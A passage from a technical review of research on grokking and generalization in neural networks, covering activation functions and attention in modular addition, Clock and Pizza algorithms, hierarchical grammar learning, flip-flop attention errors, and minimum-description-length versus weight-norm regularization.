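With weaker weight decay, GELU was the fastest, and ReLU's mean delay was 4.3 times as long. On multiplication modulo 97, it was 3.8 times as long. Manir and Rupa suggest that both kinds of network generalize at the same weight norm, which GELU networks reach sooner. In single runs that tracked the norm, they report that GELU was 6.9 times as fast, but the GELU run had twice the weight decay of the ReLU run. With matching decay, GELU took 54,000 steps and ReLU took 180,000, a 3.3-fold difference, and the norms at generalization were still close.

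*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. It analyzes a network with one hidden layer that starts from small weights. Near zero, an activation function behaves like a straight line plus a term proportional to the square of its input. If a neuron adds a value u for the first number to a value v for the second, squaring the sum gives u² + 2uv + v². The middle term contains the product of u and v, which the Fourier algorithm needs.

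In this theory, each wave in a neuron's weights grows in proportion to the activation function's curvature at zero, while weight decay shrinks it. A wave that starts too weak dies out. The curvature is about 0.8 for GELU and zero for tanh, so waves in tanh networks initially lack this source of growth. The theory does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The prediction fits the poor results for tanh at λ = 0.0005, but at λ = 0.002 tanh did better than GELU, probably because the GELU networks could not fit the data at all.

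In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) tested seven additions to multilayer perceptrons on sparse parity and on a classification task with some false labels. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, gave the strongest and most consistent benefit, followed by removing connections. In models that compute weighted sums, Notsawo and colleagues found that depth can also favor sparse solutions without any explicit penalty.

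### Transformers and perceptrons

Manir and Rupa also compared one-layer transformers with the four-layer GELU perceptrons at λ = 0.0005. All ten runs generalized. The mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformers and 45,600 for the perceptrons. The delay varied much more for the transformers, from 30,000 to 76,000 steps, compared with 40,000 to 54,000 for the perceptrons.

The transformers also used a different optimizer, AdamW at λ = 1, while the perceptrons used gradient descent with momentum. The small difference between the two groups therefore doesn't show that architecture matters little, because the optimizers could have hidden a larger effect of architecture.

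After choosing the best λ for each architecture, Manir and Rupa measured mean delays of 50,800 steps for transformers and 26,800 for perceptrons, a ratio of 1.90. They describe this as the true effect of architecture and say that the first comparison used a poor λ for the transformer. But the transformer's mean was the same at both values of λ, so the whole change between the two comparisons came from the perceptron. With only five runs per architecture and transformer delays that varied so much, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

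Comparisons that use one optimizer for both architectures are more informative. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained every network with AdamW and measured how fast the squared weight norm fell after memorization, as a fraction of the rate that weight decay alone would produce. The fraction was 0.24 for one-layer transformers, 0.21 for perceptrons, 0.37 for one kind of two-layer transformer, and about 0.18 for another that used layer normalization. Changing the details of a transformer thus affected the fraction more than removing attention did.

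They also fitted a formula for the delay using one-layer transformers at a single setting. Its predictions were off by an average of 17.7% across 26 runs with other settings. Adding perceptrons brought the total to 34 runs and the average error to 18.0%.

Attention may slow learning when the network does not need it. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), a network without attention generalized faster than a transformer trained with the same settings, and was just as accurate. The network without attention receives the representations of both numbers side by side, whereas a transformer has to learn to bring them together.

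### How the Pizza method adds

Zhong and colleagues' work on the Clock and Pizza methods is about which general solution a network reaches. Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles, as in the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7. The Pizza solves the same sum without multiplying its inputs:

1. The network represents 5 as the point (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 as (−0.901, −0.434).
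2. It averages the points, which gives (−0.562, −0.704). The line from the center of the circle through this midpoint has half the angle of the sum, or differs from it by half a turn.
3. It takes absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can do together. The difference |−0.562| − |−0.704| is −0.143. The same calculation with axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.794. These stand in for the cosine and sine of the full angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
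4. For each candidate answer c, it multiplies −0.143 by cos(wc) and 0.794 by sin(wc), where w = 2π/7, and adds the results.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.14 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.74 | −0.71 |

The highest score is at 2, as with the Clock, but the peak is lower, mainly because the midpoint lies inside the circle. Its distance from the center is 0.90 here, but only 0.22 for 0 + 3, because 0 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. In the networks Zhong and colleagues studied, with p = 59, the distance could be as small as 0.03.

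Several circles with different frequencies make up for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 33%. With three circles it was 91%, and with six it was 100%. Some of the extra circles had doubled angles, which bring nearly opposite numbers close together. A Clock network reached 100% with only three circles.

### What moves a network between Clock and Pizza

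Zhong and colleagues varied how much a one-layer transformer could use attention. They replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the transformer has ordinary attention. At α = 0 it weights every input equally, so it is in effect a perceptron.

Two measures distinguish Pizza networks from Clock networks. The first compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses are nearly identical in a Pizza network but usually differ in a Clock network, where the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. The similarity was 99% in a typical Pizza network and 33% in a typical Clock network. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low when the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

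High values of α led to Clock networks and low values to Pizza networks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to a higher α in wider networks. The researchers suggest that attention helps a network multiply its inputs, while greater width mainly strengthens the other layers. A single network can also use both methods, with some circles for each.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Among the one-layer transformers with 100% held-out accuracy, only 34% had clearly circular representations of the numbers. The share was 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. Some may have used imperfect circles, because the threshold for a circle was strict. Even so, the deeper transformers were just as accurate but much less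 likely to reach a solution that researchers could recognize.

### Are they the same algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing. They start from an earlier finding that each neuron in the first layer after attention adds a wave for a to a wave for b, both with the same frequency. If the two waves also have the same phase φ, the neuron's input is

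cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor on the right is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers, as in the Pizza method. The inputs to all neurons of one frequency fill a flat disk when plotted together. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs instead preserve both angles and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the single circle that the Clock method predicts can't occur.

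The researchers tested this on trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, which is consistent with a disk. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. Only a perceptron that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, with four dimensions each accounting for about 25% of the variation.

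This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer share a first step. But Zhong and colleagues still measured differences in the complete networks, such as how strongly the final scores depend on the distance between a and b. Those differences may arise because later layers combine the same intermediate values differently.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the methods as versions of one general algorithm, an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders of a number below 91 when divided by 7 and 13 are enough to identify it. If the remainder is 3 when dividing by 7, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder is 10 when dividing by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In a trained network, the neurons of one frequency raise the scores of a group of answers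 that includes the correct one, and several frequencies together single it out. The groups don't have sharp boundaries, so the method also works when p is prime.

This description fits both the Clock and the Pizza, but it leaves out how a network computes its waves. Whether the two count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description should include.

The same work found that architecture had a larger effect on the number of frequencies. Perceptrons with one hidden layer used nearly every available frequency when they had no trained representation of the numbers. Adding a trained representation or a second hidden layer cut this to a handful. That helps explain why the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used only a few frequencies, although the largest-margin solution uses all of them.

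A theorem in the paper shows why a few frequencies are enough. For p = 113, six frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. The researchers do not know why the extra layer or the trained representation causes the drop.

Manir and Rupa also measured frequencies in one network of each kind. Five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the strength of the transformer's input weights, compared with about 75% in two perceptrons. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention produces a cleaner solution. But the transformer was also trained with a different optimizer and much stronger nominal weight decay, and one of its five frequencies was zero, which is a constant rather than a wave.

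### Attention without weight decay

If weight decay produces the general solution by shrinking certain weights, exempting those weights from decay should delay or prevent that solution. Guerrero (2026), in *Directions That Don't Drift*, applied this idea to the query and key matrices in a transformer's attention layers.

Guerrero fixed all the singular values of these matrices at 1, so the optimizer could rotate the patterns in a matrix but not strengthen or weaken them. Weight decay has no effect under this constraint, because it shrinks every singular value by the same proportion and the next correction sets them back to 1. All other weight matrices had ordinary decay with λ = 1.

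Guerrero trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table as training data, and tested two settings of Adam. The second setting averages squared gradients over a shorter period and starts with a brief warm-up. A run counted as generalizing if its held-out accuracy ever reached 95% within 20,000 epochs.

| Adam setting | Query and key matrices | Runs that generalized | Median epoch | Mean accuracy, last 5,000 epochs |
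|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 4,985 | 78% |
| First | Constrained | 4 of 5 | 8,785 | 57% |
| Second | Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 2,230 | 95% |
| Second | Constrained | 2 of 5 | 8,840 | 82% |
| Second | Frozen at their starting values | 4 of 5 | 1,932 | 88% |

The constrained networks did worse at both settings, though the difference in late accuracy was statistically significant only at the second. The constrained matrices had their own optimizer, which took large steps and kept rotating them late in training, and this could have disturbed the rest of the network. The lack of weight decay on these matrices is probably not the main reason, because the networks with frozen matrices had no decay on them either and still generalized in four of five runs, about as early as the ordinary networks.

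Guerrero concludes that the weights whose size matters for grokking are in the other parts of the network. The frozen runs partly support this, since they show that the query and key matrices need neither shrink nor learn. But the final layer received information directly from every input position, so the network could combine the two numbers without attention. A task that depends more on attention could give a different result.

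The experiment is also relevant to Li's proposal to speed up generalization by lowering the rank of these same matrices. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 cannot lose rank. Most networks with constrained matrices at the first setting and most with frozen ones still generalized, so generalization on this task does not require the rank of each matrix to fall.

Training was unstable in every version, with accuracy on the training data repeatedly falling to chance and recovering. The constrained network's large apparent advantage in the first single runs disappeared when Guerrero repeated the ordinary run with the same settings and random seed. The constrained network had finished at 97.0% held-out accuracy, while the ordinary one finished at 61.1% the first time and 97.3% the second.

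### Depth and grammar

In modular addition, every general solution gives the same answers, but grammar tasks can separate two rules that agree on all the training examples and differ on new kinds of sentences. One such task is turning statements into questions, so that "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the correct question here because "will" is the first auxiliary and also belongs to the main clause.

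The two rules turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into different questions. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The correct rule is hierarchical because it depends on how clauses are nested, not on word order alone.

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Shikhar Murty and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on tasks of this kind. The networks could learn the hierarchical rule, but only after training far beyond the point where accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences stopped improving. Transformers of intermediate depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones. The researchers could identify the best depth by measuring how closely a network's internal computation followed a tree structure, but not from its accuracy on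 familiar sentences.

Later work focuses more on what the network has to predict. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Kabir Ahuja and colleagues compared training objectives. Transformers trained to predict every next word consistently learned the hierarchical rule, probably because predicting the words of the statement also teaches a network how clauses fit together. Those trained with other objectives, such as producing only the question from a given statement, often did not learn the rule. Ahuja and colleagues also found that some parts of a single trained network followed the hierarchical rule while others followed word order.

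The training sentences matter as well. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found that networks learned the hierarchical rule when the data included clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, as in "the dog that the cats chase barks". Simpler sentences favored rules based on word order. When the data contained few distinct sentence structures, networks tended to memorize individual patterns instead of learning either rule. With intermediate data, the outcome varied between random starts.

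These findings are compatible with an effect of depth, since a network could need both suitable data and enough layers to process nested clauses. But they mean that the best depth in one experiment may not carry over to another objective or set of sentences. As with weight decay, the useful range depends on the rest of the training setup.

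## Rules that must hold beyond the training range

Modular addition has no equivalent of the new kinds of sentences in the grammar tasks. Its table is finite, so a network that gets every entry right has no other inputs to fail on. Held-out pairs only combine familiar numbers in new ways, since each number appears in about 68 training pairs when a network trains on 30% of the table for p = 113.

High held-out accuracy on addition modulo p shows only that a method works for the p numbers in the task. Many rules must work for inputs of any length. On such tasks, a method that makes a small error at each step can pass every test on short inputs and still fail on longer ones.

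### Remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses a very simple task of this kind, named after the electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each sequence alternates between instructions and bits. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" means the next bit doesn't matter, and after "read" the network must output the bit stored most recently. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

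Each sequence had 256 instructions. In the training data, 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". The researchers tested the networks on sparse sequences, with 98% ignore instructions, and on dense ones, with 10%. All of these sequences could occur in training, but most would be extremely rare. The chance that the 100 instructions before a read include no write is about 1 in 38,000 in the training data and 37% in the sparse sequences.

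The baseline was a six-layer transformer with 19 million weights, trained on 160,000 sequences using AdamW with λ = 0.1. Apart from a few runs that had not finished learning, the transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary sequences, but most made errors on sparse or dense sequences. This error rate varied widely among 500 runs of the baseline, and it rose and fell during individual runs while accuracy on ordinary sequences stayed flat.

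An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a small memory from each step to the next, did far better. With 133,000 weights and a twentieth of the training data, it made no errors in any of 100 runs.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find out what would reduce the errors:

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Different strengths of weight decay | No setting removed them |
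| Dropout of 0.5 on the embeddings (the values that represent each input symbol) | About 100 times fewer on sparse sequences |
| Attention sharpening | About 10 times fewer, with the clearest gains on sparse sequences |
| Fixed instead of trained position signals | Fewer on dense sequences, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| More ordinary training data, or more training steps | Fewer on sparse sequences, more on dense ones |
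| Larger or smaller networks | No consistent trend |
| Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data | Far fewer on both, and none in 6 of 25 runs |
| LSTM instead of a transformer | None in 100 of 100 runs |

Attention sharpening penalizes a network for spreading attention over many positions. One version penalizes entropy, which is 6.2 if the network attends equally to 512 positions and 0 if it attends to only one.

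Adding rare sequences to the training data worked best among the transformers, but it also brought the test sequences into the training range. The result therefore shows that transformers can learn to handle these sequences, but not that they can extend a rule to sequences outside that range. A run with no errors on the roughly 700,000 sparse and dense test reads could still have an error rate of a few per million.

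### Why attention slips

The transformers did not fail for lack of capacity, since Liu and colleagues proved that two layers with one attention head each are enough for the task. One difficulty is that attention never ignores a position completely. It gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula. If all scores lie between −s and s, the largest possible weight on one of T positions is

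1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−2s))

If attention scores lie between −4 and 4, softmax can put at most 85% of its attention on one position out of 512, and at most 37% on one out of 5,120. The size of the query and key weights limits the range of scores, so weight decay could make it harder for a network to single out one position in a long sequence. But the remaining attention does no harm if the other positions contribute nothing to the output.

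Sharper attention creates a different problem, because it can concentrate on the wrong write. Liu and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model whose position signal grows steadily along the sequence. Its attention scores include a term c × i × j, where i is the current position, j is the position it attends to, and c depends on the trained weights. As the sequence gets longer, a positive c eventually gives a recent ignored symbol a higher score than the write that matters, while a negative c eventually gives an old write a higher score than the latest one. The model can be right at every length only if c is exactly zero, but a c close to zero is enough to fit sequences of limited length.

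A model trained on sequences of length 500 showed this kind of drift. On a sequence of length 834 with only two writes, it attended to the correct write at first, but later in the sequence its attention moved to recent symbols that carried no information about the stored bit.

### Later attempts

A more recent transformer design passes both flip-flop tests. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) changes how attention measures distance. Its method, threshold relative attention, discards every position with a score of zero or below, then counts distance only among the rest. If the network discards the ignored symbols, the last write is the nearest remaining write, however many ignore instructions follow it.

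They trained small four-layer transformers on the flip-flop task and counted a sequence as correct only if every answer was right. This is a strict standard. A dense sequence has about 115 reads, so an error rate of 1% per read would leave only 31% of sequences fully correct. The results are averages over four random starts:

| How the transformer represents position | Dense sequences correct | Sparse sequences correct |
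|---|---|---|
| No position signal | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Rotary encoding, common in language models | 100% | 72.8% |
| Forgetting Transformer, which fades out distant symbols | 100% | 93.4% |
| Contextual encoding, which counts relevant symbols but discards none | 100% | 95.1% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 100% |

The way a transformer represents position thus had a very large effect, and the same choice could help on one test and ruin performance on the other. Threshold relative attention was not perfect on every task. Opper and colleagues also trained networks to copy strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 200 to 300. Networks using threshold relative attention were right 98.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the best alternative.

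*PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that, for any length n, some two-layer transformer with PaTH attention solves the flip-flop task with accuracy above 1 − 1/n^100 on inputs up to that length. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, which was already true of ordinary transformers, but not that training finds them.

Another approach is to train a transformer to write out its intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this led to robust rules, though they did not test it themselves. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a less encouraging result on a task that requires tracking a changing state. After training on sequences up to length 20, a transformer that wrote out its steps was 99% accurate at length 20, 53% at length 23 and 0% at length 30. An LSTM generalized perfectly to the longer sequences.

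Recurrence may not be enough if the network also has attention. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) studied networks that combine the two on a task that needs both state tracking and recall. When both parts were trained together, attention learned shortcuts that failed on longer inputs. Training attention later prevented this, so the order of training can also act as a regularizer.

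### A network that counts exactly

If training does not reach an exact rule, either the search failed to find it or another solution scores better on the objective. Researchers can tell which by building a perfect network by hand and checking whether it scores better than the trained one.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM with three memory values that is correct for every n on the language aⁿbⁿ, in which each string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network predicts each next symbol. After the first b, the rest of the string is determined, including where it ends. One memory value rises by 1 with each a and falls by 1 with each b, and the string ends when that value returns to zero.

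Exact counting requires large weights in an LSTM. At each step, the network multiplies its memory by a number between 0 and 1, called the forget gate. The gate must be 1 to preserve the count, but the function that produces it only approaches 1 as its input grows. An input of 5 gives 0.993, which would reduce a stored count by about half over 100 steps. The hand-built network uses an input of 127, which makes the gate 1 to the computer's precision. The squared weights of its memory cell add up to about 403,000.

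Lan and colleagues also trained 3,360 networks of the same size, varying the random initialization, the amount of data, ℓ1 and squared penalties, dropout, and early stopping (ending training when validation loss stops improving). The network with the best validation loss used early stopping but no penalty or dropout. Its longest training string had n = 21. The network was correct through n = 72 but failed at n = 73 because its count leaked slightly at each step. On all strings up to n = 1,500, it predicted 77.3% of the determined symbols correctly.

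To find which network scored best under each objective, they evaluated a grid of 2,601 settings around the hand-built one, along two random directions. Under both penalties, a neighboring network scored better than the perfect one. This is unsurprising because weights of 127 can shrink considerably without affecting the count. The penalties were also very strong. At λ = 0.1, the squared penalty was about 37,000, compared with a training loss of about 0.36.

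Some better-scoring neighbors were still accurate. Under the squared penalty, the best-scoring neighbor was 99.87% accurate. Under the ℓ1 penalty, the accuracy of the best-scoring neighbor ranged from 100% at λ = 0.1 to 0% at λ = 1.

### Counting bits instead of size

Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, minimum description length:

total = bits needed to write down the network + bits needed to write down the training data, given the network

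The first term replaces the penalty on weight size. It counts the bits used to encode each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign and 2k + 1 bits for a numerator or denominator that has k binary digits. The second term is the usual cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, so a symbol to which the network gives a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits.

| Weight | As a fraction | Squared weight | Bits |
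|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 127/1 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50000 | 0.0005 | 57 |

The squared penalty is highest for 127 and lowest for 0.02234, but the code needs three times as many bits for 0.02234 as for 127. A penalty on weight size therefore does not stop a network from storing information in the digits of small weights.

Lan and colleagues give an extreme example of a single number below 1 that stores a whole list of bits. The number is a sum in which the bit in place i contributes 3/4^i if it is 1 and 1/4^i if it is 0. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859. A longer list adds digits but hardly changes the size of the number. Lan and colleagues concede that gradient descent would probably not find weights like these.

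Under the description-length objective, the hand-built network had the best score in its neighborhood, about 3,920. The best score near the trained network was about 5,880. The neighborhood test is easy for the hand-built network because all the weights in its memory cell are zero or multiples of 127, and almost any random shift turns them into long fractions. A network with equally round weights that counted wrongly would probably have passed it too.

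### Starting from a perfect solution

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran a stronger test. They started the search with a perfect network, which they call a golden network, and let each objective change it. Their recurrent networks had to predict the next symbol in six languages:

- aⁿbⁿ
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters
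- Dyck-1, strings of correctly matched parentheses
- Dyck-2, which mixes parentheses and square brackets, so the network also has to remember which type it opened last
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1))
- a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

Gradient descent cannot minimize description length, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 increases its length from 13 bits to 51. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly compares two networks and replaces the one with the worse score with a randomly altered copy of the other. The search ran for up to 25,000 generations on 250 processor cores.

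Each final network's score is the number of extra bits it needed to encode the test strings, compared with encoding them using the true probabilities. In the table, the first percentage is for searches over both architecture and weights, and the second is for searches over weights alone.

| Language | Description length | ℓ1 penalty | Squared penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
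| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| English fragment | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

When the architecture could change, description length came closest to the optimum on all six languages. Much of its advantage disappeared on the three counting languages (aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1) when only the weights could change, but the advantage remained on Dyck-2 and the English fragment. The squared penalty did even worse on the English fragment than before.

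When the architecture could change, the other objectives let networks grow and memorize chance patterns in the training data. The golden network for Dyck-2 took 579 bits to describe, compared with 1,629 for the network found with the ℓ1 penalty and 2,248 for the one found with the squared penalty. The two larger networks encoded the training strings in 5% to 6% fewer bits than the true probabilities would, which is a sign of overfitting. Both also gave zero probability to some legal strings.

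The squared penalty hardly distinguished the golden network from the overfitted one. The squared weights summed to 35 for the golden network and 36 for the overfitted one, which encoded the training data in 125 fewer bits. If the loss is the total number of bits, any penalty coefficient λ below about 130 would favor the overfitted network. Description length clearly favors the golden network, because the overfitted network itself takes 1,669 more bits to encode.

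Minimizing description length did not always preserve the perfect solution either. On Dyck-2, the search replaced the perfect network with a 327-bit one that did 2.0% worse than the optimum on the test set. The replacement was 252 bits shorter and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the 500 training strings. At that rate, the perfect network would have the shorter total description only with about 29 times as much training data. On the English fragment, the search cut the network from 870 bits to 414, but the smaller network gave zero probability to some legal sentences.

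The tests provide weaker evidence about unlimited length than the languages might suggest. The Dyck-2 test contains every string of up to 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200, so it mainly checks rare short strings. The aⁿbⁿ test includes very long strings but weights them by their probability, so strings with n above 20 make up only 0.08% of the total. A network that gave zero probability to one correct symbol in each of those strings would score only about 0.9% worse. The tiny differences on the counting languages therefore do not prove that the networks count exactly.

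Abudy and colleagues also trained the golden networks for the counting languages by gradient descent, with λ = 1 and one random seed. On Dyck-1, the gap from the optimum rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with the ℓ1 penalty, to 4.4% with the squared penalty and to 1.0% with no penalty. The penalties pushed the networks away from the perfect solution faster than the training loss alone did. These runs probably stopped early in the process, since the squared penalty had reduced the sum of squared weights on aⁿbⁿ only from 719 to 708.

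The golden networks for these three languages came from earlier searches that minimized description length, so it is less surprising that the same objective preserved them. The experiments also started from a correct network under every objective, so they test whether an objective preserves a rule but don't show whether it would lead to one from a different start.

### Preferring a solution and finding it

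Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a version of description length that gradient descent can minimize. It treats each weight as a range of values instead of a single number. A weight takes few bits if the network works with a wide range of values for that weight, or if the weight is close to one of a few values that many weights share.

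One experiment tested a transformer on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The test strings were longer than those in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
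| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The general solution scored far better on the objective, taking about 3,200 times fewer bits than the one found from random weights. Gradient descent still did not find it, and accuracy on longer strings stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a simpler network with the same problem, Shaw and colleagues found that the shared values had merged into one broad cluster, which removed most of the savings in bits. They suggest this may have caused the failure.

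### Weight norm and program length

The experiments with golden networks suggest that weight size is a poor measure of simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a theorem that seems to point the other way. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For a certain class of networks, as K grows,

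(smallest possible sum of squared weights) / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

where δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The same holds for the ℓ1 norm, with δ in place of δ². For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

The proof rests on counting nonzero weights. With fixed spacing, every nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so it adds at least δ² to the sum. A weight's value carries only a limited amount of information, but its position carries more. A 4 × 4 matrix with two nonzero weights has 120 possible arrangements, so it can store almost 7 bits even if both weights have the same value. In a large network with N nonzero weights, specifying each position takes about log₂ N bits, so specifying all of them takes about N log₂ N. A short program can therefore describe any network with a small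 norm. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store any long program in a network's pattern of zero and nonzero weights so that the network runs it.

The theorem and the experiments are compatible because they concern different conditions:

- **Precision.** Fixed spacing rules out the trick of storing information in the digits of small weights. The networks in the experiments could use arbitrary fractions or ordinary floating-point numbers.
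- **Looping.** Musat's networks apply the same layers repeatedly and gain a memory position with each pass, so they can run any program. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot, and the recurrent networks in the experiments take only one step per symbol.
- **Exact choices.** Musat's networks always attend to the highest-scoring position and have no gates that only approach 1, so they don't need large weights to be exact. The hand-built LSTM needs its large weights mainly to hold its gates fully open or shut.
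- **Penalty strength.** The best solution under the penalty matches the shortest description only if λ is close to log₂(total description length) / δ². For a spacing of 0.1 and a total of 1,000 bits, this is about 1,000, whereas Abudy and colleagues used λ = 1 in their gradient descent runs.
- **Training.** The theorem describes the best possible weights and does not show that any training method reaches them.

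The theorem also applies only in the limit of very complex functions. Musat's method of storing a program in the weights works only for programs longer than about 65,000 bits. The golden networks of Abudy and colleagues took 113 to 967 bits to write down, so the theorem can't be used to predict which penalty should preserve them.

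## Which regularizers give the more readable network

A network can follow a rule perfectly and still be hard to describe. To test whether the regularizer affects how hard, researchers need networks that were trained differently but all answer correctly. Nanda and colleagues measured such networks on modular addition.

### Weight decay and dropout compared

For each network that generalized, the study counted the key frequencies, calculated the Gini coefficient of the input weights, and measured how much of the variance in the logits a weighted sum of cosines explained. The networks' answers were nearly all correct.

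| Training | Runs | Key frequencies | Gini coefficient | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one layer, p = 113 | 6 | 2 to 5 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 64% to 99% |
| Weight decay, one layer, p = 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 95% to 99% |
| Weight decay, one layer, p = 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 89% to 98% |
| Weight decay, two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 0.55 to 0.68 | 84% to 92% |
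| Dropout of 0.2, one layer, p = 113 | 3 | 8 to 9 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 71% to 74% |
| Dropout of 0.5, one layer, p = 113 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 86% to 89% |

The cosine formula explained more than 90% of the variance in 14 of the 16 one-layer networks with weight decay. The exceptions were a p = 53 network, at 88.5%, and the p = 113 network trained on 80% of the table, at 64%. The p = 113 network had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41, which separate the answers poorly, since an answer wrong by 3 scores 1.85 when the right one scores 2. Yet its test loss was only about 0.0000006, which requires a clear gap between right and wrong answers. It may have also relied on other waves too weak to count as key frequencies.

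The two regularizers differ most clearly in their Gini coefficients. If 5 of the 56 frequencies are equally strong and the rest are equally weak, a Gini coefficient of 0.76 means that each strong frequency is almost 60 times as strong as a weak one. A coefficient of 0.20 means that it is only about four times as strong. The regularizers differ less clearly in explained variance, where the networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 overlap with the two-layer networks trained with weight decay.

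A network can fit the formula poorly and still give correct answers. If nine equal waves give the right answer a score of 9, the scores of the wrong answers have a standard deviation of about 2. If the formula explains 71% of the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If that part behaves like random noise, it will seldom give a wrong answer the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues conjecture that dropout may force a network to keep redundant copies of its computation, and that the dropout networks may also have needed more training, since they seemed to generalize much later. The second conjecture is plausible because Truong found that small networks keep simplifying long after they generalize. Nanda's team also suggests that the networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 fitted the formula worst because they were worse at the task. But poor performance can't explain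 the low Gini coefficients at a rate of 0.5, since two of the three networks at that rate had lower test losses than any weight-decay network in the table.

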